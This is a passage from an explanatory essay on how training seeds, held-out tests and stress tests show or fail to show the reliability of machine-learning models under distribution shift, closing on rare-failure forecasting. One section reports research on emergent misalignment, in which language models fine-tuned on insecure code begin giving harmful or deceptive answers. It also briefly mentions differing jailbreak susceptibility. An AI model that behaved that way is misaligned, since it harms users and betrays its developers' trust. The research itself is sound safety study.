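| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Pixelation increased the spread about twentyfold for the standard networks, as did changed contrast for the larger ones. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which run would cope best with the altered photographs. On ObjectNet, held-out accuracy was somewhat informative for the larger networks, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

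The average loss of accuracy was much larger than the spread between runs. Pixelation lowered the standard networks' accuracy by 56 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 points between runs. A developer who knew the average result for pixelated photographs could therefore predict any single run's accuracy quite well. The seed affected the overall score much less than the kind of shift and the choice of network did.

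However, networks with similar scores can often disagree about individual images. The standard networks were all about equally accurate on ObjectNet, but two of them gave different answers for 51% of its images, compared with 24% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. For the larger networks, the figures were 25% and 9%. The standard deviations in the table therefore understate the uncertainty about the answer for a particular photograph.

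The medical experiments used fewer runs. In one, the developers trained ten classifiers for diabetic retinopathy by adapting a pre-trained network to retinal photographs, varying only the random starting weights. The classifiers' scores varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the held-out test. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the held-out test, so some extra variation was inevitable. After allowing for test size, D'Amour's team calculated a probability of 0.007 that chance would produce a difference this large.

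Two of these classifiers also differed markedly on the new camera in how well their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease, although the match was nearly identical on the four familiar camera types. A clinic that referred every patient above a fixed probability could therefore refer quite different numbers of patients depending on the seed.

The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten classifiers varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but for three of the four types tested, sampling noise could explain the variation. For the fourth, the probability of that much variation by chance was 0.03, but four independent tests would produce at least one result that extreme by chance about 11% of the time.

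### How much of the spread is luck

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gives the strongest reason for caution about treating differences in test accuracy between seeds as real differences in quality. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points in test accuracy. But when Jordan split the test photographs into halves, the best quarter of the networks on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other.

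Most of the apparent luck therefore belonged to the particular test photographs. Each network gets some borderline photographs right and others wrong, almost as if it tossed a separate coin for each. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify test photograph i, and n the number of photographs. The coin tosses alone produce a variance of Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n², so for a large test set

true variance ≈ observed variance − (1/n²) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

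The true variance is the variance between runs that would remain with an unlimited supply of test photographs. Jordan observed a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the coin tosses alone would produce 0.145. Subtracting the squares of these figures, which are the variances, gives a true standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points. Jordan's more precise estimate is 0.033.

A clinic can use a simpler formula when there are only two possible answers. If the true differences between runs are negligible and the share of runs that give an answer matches how often that answer is correct, the standard deviation of the test error is about √(e/2n), where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test cases. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 test photographs, that is 0.7 points. The highest and lowest test scores of ten equally good classifiers would typically be about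 two points apart, and the clinic would gain nothing by choosing the highest-scoring one.

This result supports the argument's claim that held-out scores cannot separate the runs. It would undermine the third premise only if the true differences between runs were just as small on shifted inputs, and Jordan found that they were larger. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the true standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary validation photographs and 0.071 on a newer collection meant to match them. It was 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on artistic renditions and 0.257 on sketches. With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, the best and worst of 50 runs would on average differ by more than a point in their accuracy on sketches.

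Seeds that did well on one shift seldom did well on another. Networks that did better on sketches also tended to do better on artistic renditions, many of which look like sketches, but one score accounted for only 14% of the variation in the other. The figure was below 1% for every other pair of collections. A developer who tries many seeds and keeps the best one for sketches should therefore expect almost no benefit on objects in odd positions.

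Some training procedures are unstable even on familiar inputs. Jordan trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The true standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. It is therefore worth training the larger model several times and keeping the run that does best on validation data, whereas the best run of the smaller model is mostly just lucky. But a stable test score does not guarantee stable behaviour when the inputs shift. McCoy's 100 copies, which varied so much on swapped sentences, were of the smaller size.

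### Runs that either succeed or fail

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds for each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two groups, one that could mostly do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. In some cases hardly any runs scored near the average, though readers given only the average and standard deviation could assume that most did.

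Scoring answers only as right or wrong can create an artificial gap between training runs, since one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong. Zhao's team checked for this by replacing accuracy with a continuous measure based on the model's worst loss on any single digit or symbol in each example, and the runs still fell into two groups.

As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model at each size might therefore report an abrupt new ability at a size where only the odds of success had changed. There was a true minimum depth, though, as networks with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were.

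The same split appeared in a larger pre-trained model, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters. Zhao's team gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights, then trained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10% questions.

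The multiple-choice test was close to the training data, so it shows that runs can split but not how they handle unfamiliar inputs. The longer additions do test unfamiliar inputs. In both cases, the average score can be one that no run gets. If 70% of runs solve nearly every sum and 30% solve almost none, the average is about 70%, and a developer who trains five models has a 17% chance of getting none of the failing kind.

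### Random choices made during pre-training

Most of these experiments repeated only the last stage of training. McCoy's copies all started from the same pre-trained weights, and the retinal classifiers also shared a single set, so neither experiment could show the effect of random choices made during pre-training. To vary those choices too, D'Amour's team trained BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to each of two language tasks. They then measured how closely the models' associations between professions and gender followed US employment statistics. On a sentence-similarity task, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all 100 models performed the task about equally well. Both stages of training contributed to the spread.

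Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied the earlier stage with far more runs. They trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city by a code and never gave its coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each connected two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The stress test mixed cities from both groups.

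The pre-training losses of the 278 models lay within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models reached 30%. The 27 models with the lowest loss included just two of those 15, so loss was a poor guide to which models would do well. Accuracy on held-out examples from within one group was no better a guide. The median model reached 89% on that test, and models that failed on mixed examples scored as well on it as those that succeeded.

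Repeating only the fine-tuning would have hidden most of this variation. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, and the seed made a large difference only for models near the borderline between good and poor.

The researchers also tested why the models differed. To handle mixed examples well, a model seems to need an internal map in which all the cities have sensible positions. When the researchers supplied the true coordinates inside the network, accuracy on mixed examples rose from 17% to 90%, but shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. In another experiment, training two poor models to imitate a good model's internal activity raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate only its outputs did not help. Two models can give nearly the same answers throughout pre-training and still differ in what they can later learn to do.

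The city task is artificial and the networks are small, so these percentages do not carry over to commercial language models. But evidence from larger models also suggests that the pre-training run is important. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 safety-trained models and found that the pre-training run affects which harmful requests a model refuses far more than the seed of its safety training does.

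### Two seeds and a harmful side effect

Large models are expensive to train, so researchers often have only two or three runs. A recent example is Schreiber and Goldstein's (2026) study of emergent misalignment, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and fine-tuned the same models on secure code for comparison. Another language model scored 720 sentence completions from each on a scale from 0 to 10, and a model counted as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

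Two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. In each of the three mixed cases, the seed without a significant result still had a lower average score after training on insecure code. For Llama-3.1-70B, the score dropped by 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger drop was significant. These cases therefore do not prove that the seed switched the effect on or off. Both seeds may have produced the same tendency at different strengths, with one just below the threshold.

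Two seeds are too few to estimate how often a model becomes misaligned. If a model became misaligned in half of all runs, there would be a 50% chance that one of two runs showed the effect, a 25% chance that both did and a 25% chance that neither did. Even if it became misaligned in 75% of runs, one pair of runs in 16 would look entirely safe. With 12 models tested, it would not be surprising if one looked safe by this kind of chance. The seven models without a significant result may be resistant, but with only two runs each, chance could also explain their results.

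Stopping early usually avoided misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps during fine-tuning and looked for the last version without significant misalignment. In five of the seven misaligned runs, this version had learned at least 90% of the coding task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. But the safe stopping point varied with the seed. Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24 of 40 with one seed and only until step 12 with the other. A developer who applied the limit from one run to the next could therefore stop too late, so each run needs its own checks.

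Chance in training may not be the main cause of this effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning to look for other solutions. They found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. In that case, a developer could not have avoided the problem by retraining and choosing a better-aligned run.

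In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes. They then trained one recipe three times with different seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek benchmark. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had been studying. With only two of these runs, they might have judged the recipe unstable or very stable depending on which two they had, since the two highest scores differ by only 0.2 points.

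They calculated how many runs a fair comparison would need. For a standard deviation σ between runs and a true difference Δ between two recipes, the number of seeds per recipe is about

n = 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ/Δ)²

With σ = 4.4 points, a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 6.3 points at the usual 5% significance level requires 11 seeds per recipe. A difference of 3.2 points requires 40. These seed counts are rough because the value of σ comes from only three runs.

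The seed affected the models' answer format more than their reasoning language. All three reasoned almost entirely in Greek, but one failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The fine-tuning examples constantly showed reasoning in Greek, so the models had little chance to learn to reason in another language. A single run can therefore be good evidence about some behaviours but not others.

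### When the architecture decides

A developer can sometimes rule out variation between seeds by design. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) studied networks that predict what happens after a robot acts. The networks were equivariant, which means that rotating the whole scene and the robot's action together rotates the network's internal description and its prediction by the same amount. The arrangement of the weights guarantees this, whatever values training gives them.

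The consequence follows in three steps:

1. Rotating the scene rotates both the network's prediction and its description of the true outcome.
2. The error is the difference between these two, so it rotates as well.
3. Rotation changes the direction of an error but not its length, so the size of the error stays the same.

If a physical situation behaves the same in every direction, a network with that symmetry built in and trained on a quarter of all orientations is provably just as accurate on the rest. Wang's experiments matched this result, as they had to if the program was correct. Ordinary networks trained on the same restricted data did much worse on unfamiliar orientations, where their error in a three-dimensional task was typically 17 times as large as on familiar ones.

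Wang also trained five models of each kind to control a simulated robot that pushes a block into position. The equivariant models' error in the block's angle was about the same in familiar and unfamiliar orientations, with an average difference of 1.0°. The ordinary models' error was 9.6° larger in unfamiliar orientations. The architecture, rather than the seed, accounted for this contrast, so training the ordinary network a second or third time would only have confirmed the failure.

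The guarantee keeps the error the same across rotations but does not make it small. In the three-dimensional task, the equivariant network's squared error was still 43% of the error from predicting that nothing would move. The proof covers only changes that the designer has built in, here rotations, and not others such as a heavier block or a slippery table. It also assumes that the world behaves the same way in every direction. When Wang changed the simulation so that this was no longer true, the equivariant network's error on unfamiliar orientations rose.

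### When seeds matter

The third premise is true for some training pipelines and distribution shifts but not others. For the seed to change behaviour on an unfamiliar input, more than one solution must fit the training data, training must have a fair chance of reaching each, and the solutions must behave differently on that input. McCoy's sentence swaps met all three conditions. In CoinRun, more than one goal fit the training data, but training reached the same wrong goal with several seeds. The architecture of Wang's networks ruled out every solution that treated orientations differently.

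Differences between repeated runs show that training has left some behaviour to chance, but agreement among a few runs is only weak evidence that it hasn't. If 10% of runs produce a model with a serious fault, three runs have only a 27% chance of including a faulty one, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Where possible, the runs should also repeat pre-training, because repeating only the final stage doesn't vary the earlier random choices, which may matter more.

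Even a precise failure rate across training runs describes the pipeline rather than the particular model a clinic installs. If one in ten retinal classifiers trained the same way fails on a new camera, a clinic with one of them has to test it on photographs from that camera to find out whether it fails.

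## What held-out tests and stress tests can establish

A clinic that tests its own classifier on photographs from the new camera gets direct evidence about the model it will use. That evidence is stronger if the clinic tests more photographs and if they closely match the ones it will receive later. Held-out tests are the more common source of evidence, but the argument's fourth premise is that all the good models get nearly the same held-out score, so a developer cannot tell from the score which of them they have.

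### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of the inputs it will receive in use, and a developer tests it on n inputs drawn independently from the same source.

1. The chance that a single test succeeds is 1 − p.
2. The chance that all n tests succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, a run without failures would be surprising, so the developer can reject that value with 95% confidence.
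4. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the borderline is p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. This means that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, at most one developer in 20 would see no failures in 3,000 tests. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% probability of a rate below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe beforehand. If a few tests fail, the developer can still claim a bound, but it rises to 0.16% with one failure in 3,000 tests and to 0.35% with five.

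This bound holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose a clinic takes ten photographs of each of 300 patients, and the classifier tends to get all of a patient's photographs right or all of them wrong. The 3,000 photographs then provide little more information than 300 independent tests would, and the bound is nearer 1%.

The model and its surroundings must also stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who describes such reasoning as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". A developer who retrains a model after finding a failure therefore has to start counting again, because the new model may fail on inputs that the old one handled.

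This bound supports the fourth premise. If ten classifiers correctly classify the same 3,000 Canon photographs, each has the same 0.1% upper bound on its error rate for Canon photographs, even if half of the classifiers would fail on most Nikon photographs.

### When use differs from testing

The bound survives a change in the mix of inputs if someone can limit how large the change is. Suppose no input is more than W times as common in use as in testing. Let fail(x) be 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 if it succeeds. Then

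failure rate in use = Σ p_use(x) · fail(x) ≤ W · Σ p_test(x) · fail(x) = W · (failure rate in testing)

A draft standard on the robustness of neural networks from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser that is tested on equal numbers of men and women and then serves a group that is 80% male. Men's share of the users is 1.6 times their share of the test (W = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6), so an error rate of at most 0.1% in testing becomes at most 0.16% in use.

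A larger W raises the bound more. If dark photographs make up 0.5% of a clinic's test photographs and 10% of those it later receives, W is 20 and the bound rises from 0.1% to 2%. This is the worst case, in which every failure is on a dark photograph, but the tests can hardly rule it out. Only about 15 of the 3,000 test photographs were dark, and 15 successes rule out only failure rates above 18% on dark photographs. If the classifier failed on 18% of dark photographs, those failures alone would affect 1.8% of all photographs in use.

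The most efficient remedy is to test more dark photographs. If 300 of them produce no failures, the bound on the failure rate for dark photographs falls to 1%, and the most they can contribute to the overall rate falls to 0.1%. Another 3,000 ordinary photographs would include only about 15 more dark ones.

If an input that occurs in use could never have occurred in testing, W is infinite and the formula gives no bound. For example, a classifier tested only on adults might fail on every child. A clinic that knows at most 5% of its patients will be children can still conclude that they will add at most 5 percentage points to the overall error rate, but it has to learn the share of children from a source other than the test.

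### Failure rates too low to test

For some uses, even a failure rate of one in a million is far too high. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli asked whether testing could ever show that software was safe enough to control an aircraft. They took a typical requirement, a probability of failure of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for a failure is more than a million years if one copy is tested, and still 114 years if 10,000 copies are tested at once.

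Repairing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. In one program, repairs cut the probability of failure per input from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Testers can run software much faster than real time if it normally receives few inputs. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A retinal classifier may receive only a few photographs an hour, so it too could be tested faster than real time. But 1.3 years of tests at a tenth of a second each would require more than 400 million inputs, and specialists would need far longer than 1.3 years to determine the right answers.

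Engineers who certify critical software accept this limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

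*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to self-driving cars, which rely on trained models. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

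If a fleet does have fatal crashes, measuring its death rate takes far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. A safer fleet would have to drive even farther.

A larger fleet would finish sooner, but the public would already be sharing the road with it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) therefore suggests that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many are in use. The experience of the robotaxi company Waymo supports this. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. Those miles do not settle the question about deaths, because they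 included serious crashes and Waymo groups deaths together with serious injuries. But they give strong evidence about more common outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58.

Even this record covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. W is infinite for a snowstorm in an unmapped town, and would remain infinite after another 271 million miles in Phoenix.

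### Three kinds of stress test

Stress tests target the gaps that held-out tests leave. D'Amour and colleagues treat each stress test as a check on a contract, which is an explicit statement of how the model should behave that an experiment can prove false. For example, "the classifier's accuracy on patients over 70 is within three points of its overall accuracy" is a contract, while "the classifier works on all patients" is too vague to check. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test, and *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses the same division in its work on prostate cancer.

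A stratified test splits an ordinary test set into subgroups and scores each one separately. A classifier that is right on 950 of 1,000 patients might be right on 873 of the 900 patients under 70 (97%) but only 77 of the 100 older ones (77%), a gap that the overall 95% conceals. The test needs no new cases, only a record of the trait that defines the subgroups, here each patient's age. However, small subgroups give imprecise results. D'Amour and colleagues had only 109 test photographs of the darkest skin type they examined, which they considered too few for a reliable estimate.

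A shifted test scores the model on data that differ from the training distribution in a chosen way. The developer can alter existing test inputs, for example by adding noise, or collect new ones from another camera, hospital or country. ISO/IEC gives the example of testing a recogniser on Austrian German when it was built for the German used in Germany. A poor result does not necessarily mean that the recogniser is defective, since nobody designed it for Austrians, but they can learn from the result what to expect.

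An average score on shifted data can hide changes that cancel out. If brightening 1,000 photographs turns 50 right diagnoses into wrong ones and 50 wrong diagnoses into right ones, accuracy stays the same although 100 diagnoses have changed. A contrastive test avoids this by comparing the model's answers on matched inputs that differ in one respect. D'Amour and colleagues measured the gender associations of their sentence-similarity models this way. They compared the score for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the score for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". A model that does not associate doctors with either sex should give the two pairs the same score on average.

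Contrastive tests often need no labels. A developer can add a random web address to a customer review and check that the model's verdict stays the same, without knowing whether the verdict was right. But a model that gives the same answer to everything passes all such tests, so they are useful only alongside a measure of accuracy. Some contrasts should change the output, and a test can check the direction of the change. Adding a cheerful phrase to the review, for instance, should not make the model clearly less confident that the review is positive.

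The ISO/IEC draft requires developers to justify the pass mark for a stress test and to set it before they run the test. Otherwise, a developer who sees accuracy fall by eight points could then decide that a fall of ten points is acceptable.

All of these tests depend on somebody thinking of the conditions to test. ISO/IEC recommends that developers find them either by breaking down the intended use, for example into weather, lighting and types of road, or by working back from failures in the field to the conditions that caused them. Under the draft, developers should also test meaningful combinations of conditions, and even twenty yes-or-no conditions give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Automated search can do some of this work, but someone still has to specify where to search and what counts as a failure.

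Jordan's comparison of seeds showed that passing one stress test does not make a model likely to pass another, so a developer who has tested a model on brightness and fog still has to test it on blur.

### Testing a pipeline and testing a model

A developer who will use only one model can still learn about the pipeline by training and testing nine others. If the ten models, trained with different seeds, behave alike on dark photographs but differ widely on photographs from Nikon cameras, the developer knows to test the chosen model most thoroughly on Nikon photographs and to add a requirement about them to the training or validation.

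The ten runs are also evidence about the next version. Many companies retrain their models regularly, and each new model is another draw from the same pipeline. The formula for failure-free tests also applies here, with each training run counting as one test. Since 0.05 to the power of 1/10 is 0.74, ten passing runs are compatible with a 26% chance that the next run fails. If a company retrains every three months, the same ten runs are compatible with a 70% chance that at least one of the next year's four models fails.

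The released model still needs its own tests, because it may behave differently from models trained with other seeds. If it passes 3,000 well-chosen tests, the resulting bound on its failure rate holds even if every other seed would have produced a model that failed. A developer can usually gather both kinds of evidence, because the same labelled photographs can be used to test all ten models and the extra requirement is mostly computing time. But if the developer uses those photographs to pick the best of the ten, that model's score on them overstates its performance, and it needs to be tested on new photographs.

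Random seeds explore a pipeline's possible models only by chance. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) instead proposes training a set of models under constraints that make them rely on different features. This can reveal features that ordinary training always misses, as may have happened in CoinRun, where every seed learned to run to the end of the level. The paper uses the number of good models that can coexist under these constraints to measure how far the data are from determining a unique solution, but this number doesn't give a failure rate for any of the models.

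### Accuracy on the line

Testing a model under every condition takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to infer its performance on a new source from its performance on the old one. General theorems offer little help because they only limit the change in accuracy to some measure of distance between the two sources. When dark photographs go from 0.5% to 10% of the total, a common measure gives a distance of 9.5 points, so a classifier with 99.9% accuracy on the old source is guaranteed only 90.4% on the new one. The bound with W = 20 guarantees 98% in the same case.

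Real models are often far more regular than such theorems require. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, on pairs of familiar and shifted test sets. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data, and for many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a straight line.

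The axes use a scale that replaces each accuracy with the point along a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If the shift lowers every model by 0.5 on this scale, a model with 84% accuracy falls to 69%, and one with 97.7% falls to 93%. Anyone who knows the line can predict a new model's accuracy under the shift from its held-out score alone.

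| Training data | Shifted test data | Share of variation that the line explains |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | newly collected photographs of the same kind | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | the same photographs with artificial fog | 99.0% |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst-scoring region | 98.4% |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | cameras in other places | 88.1% |
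| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | cameras in other places | 53.6% |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line rather than away from it. This is evidence against the argument's third and fourth premises, at least for average accuracy. Where models' results lie close to the line, two models with the same held-out score have nearly the same accuracy on the new source, and a model with a better held-out score is also more accurate there.

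But the exceptions are severe. On slides of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The differences persisted when Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so the random seed was not the only cause. Making strong random changes to the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it. Models also departed from the line on CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial noise, but not on those with artificial fog. Miller and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to trace this difference partly to how a shift changes the correlations within the data, but a developer could not easily have predicted the difference by looking at the pictures.

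A developer needs labelled data from the new source to find out whether a line exists, and could use those data to test the model directly. The line is therefore most useful for a shift that someone has already studied. It also summarises only average accuracy, across models that range from poor to excellent. Ten retinal classifiers whose held-out scores differ by a tenth of a point lie at almost the same point on the line, and small differences in how far they fall above or below it can matter more than their rank by held-out score.

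### Estimates without labels

A clinic often has many photographs from a new camera but no diagnoses for them. Researchers can estimate a model's accuracy on a new source from unlabelled samples like these (Monin, 2026, *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*). Two methods for this are agreement on the line and average thresholded confidence.

Agreement on the line compares several models. A developer can see whether two models agree on a photograph without knowing the right answer, and so can plot each pair's agreement on familiar photographs against its agreement on new ones. The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line as agreement. Suppose every pair's agreement falls by 1 on the transformed scale, for example from 97.7% to 84%. A model with a held-out accuracy of 95%, or 1.64 on that scale, should then fall to 0.64, or 74%.

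The correction is necessary because agreement alone greatly overestimates accuracy. D'Amour's 50 standard networks were right on only 26% of the images of everyday objects in unusual positions, yet two of them typically agreed on 49%. Both can have been right on at most 26%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

Average thresholded confidence needs only one model. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out photographs. The developer finds the confidence level that exactly 100 of the 1,000 fall below, to match the number of errors. If that level is 0.7 and 250 of 1,000 unlabelled Nikon photographs fall below it, the estimated accuracy on Nikon photographs is 75%. The estimate is too high if the new camera makes the classifier confidently wrong.

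No method of this kind can work for every shift, for the same reason that no training data could determine what a brownish patch means in a dark photograph. A classifier that always reports bleeding for such patches is either right every time or wrong every time. The photographs, its answers, its confidence and its agreement with other models are identical in both cases, so any estimate of its accuracy based on them is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one case.

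Monin tried to forecast when a model's accuracy on a new source would fall behind, without using any data from that source, even unlabelled data. Small networks learned to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the training source, a coloured pixel in the top-left corner always identified the correct group. In many runs, accuracy on digits without the pixel at first kept pace with accuracy on the training source, then fell behind. Monin recorded nine quantities during training, such as the loss, the network's confidence and the size of its weight changes, and used them to fit a simple statistical model that forecast whether a lasting gap would open within the next 200 steps.

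The forecasts were right 74% of the time on a test in which guessing would score 50%. In runs where no gap appeared, forecasts that used only the current values of the nine quantities raised false alarms about three quarters of the time or more, compared with 3% for forecasts that also used the previous 100 steps. On a network of another design, accuracy dropped to 58%, though forecasts based only on confidence and the related measure of entropy held up better. Monin also needed clean digits to identify the runs that had gone wrong, a step required to fit the forecasting model. The signal warns of a known kind of failure before it appears, but a developer who had never thought of the pixel could not have built it.

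### Forecasting rare failures

A million tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a chatbot's failure rate is below about three in a million. That still allows 30,000 failures over the ten billion messages it may receive. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion messages would include about a hundred.

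They build on an earlier method that forecasts the worst cases from near misses. It gives each test prompt a continuous risk score, for example one based on the probability p that the model begins its reply with an offensive word:

score = −ln(−ln p)

If the highest scores follow a regular pattern, the developer can extend it to rarer prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10 scores above −2, one in 100 above −1.5 and one in 1,000 above −1. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5, so one prompt in a million should score above 0.5. A score of −1 corresponds to a probability p of an offensive reply of about 7%, and a score of 0.5 to about 55%. The developer can see this risk even if no test prompt came close to a 50% chance of an offensive reply.

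In general, the method takes the k highest scores and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each score. The forecast will be wrong, and may be too low, if the true relationship curves beyond the highest scores in the test, or if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that scores much higher. On real user messages marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested.

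A better forecasting formula cannot solve the problem if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model:

1. They split a large collection of inputs at random into a small set, which plays the part of the test, and a large one, which plays the part of later use.
2. They forecast the highest scores in the large set from those in the small set.
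3. They use the error of this forecast as a loss and adjust the model to reduce it, then repeat with a new split.

A model could become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous on ordinary inputs. To discourage this, the training applies a correction for an input only if it would lower that input's risk score. Another term in the loss preserves the model's normal behaviour.

In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Training with the special loss cut the squared error of the forecast on new inputs by a factor of about 60, while training the model directly to reduce risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both lowered the worst-case risk by about the same amount. In another experiment, an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps. The special loss cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and training directly for higher reward did about as well. The special loss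 had a clear advantage only after a further statistical correction of both forecasts, when the factors were 52 for the special loss and 26 for direct training.

The gains on real toxic messages were smaller. Across 40 sets of messages, training reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3. In one example, which Schwarzer and Niekum chose because the original error was large, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low before training and within 0.3 orders of magnitude afterwards. That forecast extended only from 250 messages to 2,050, a much smaller step than from a million tests to ten billion uses.

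The training works because the large collection contains rare inputs that the small sets usually miss. If a kind of input is missing from the large collection too, it does not affect the loss. A model's near misses can therefore follow a regular pattern across all the data its developers collected, and the model can still fail without warning on a kind of input missing from that data.

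## Searching for failures and proving their absence

Developers can search for dangerous inputs rather than wait for them to turn up in a test set. Falsification means searching for an input that makes a model break a stated requirement, and verification means proving that a stated region of inputs contains none.

One failing input proves that a model can fail, and anyone can check it by running the model. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence that none exist. If a classifier fails on one billionth of the region being searched, a million random trials have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

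### A search guided by near misses

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe how engineers search for failures in machines such as aircraft and cars. The approach is called "black-box" because the search never looks inside the system. It has four parts:

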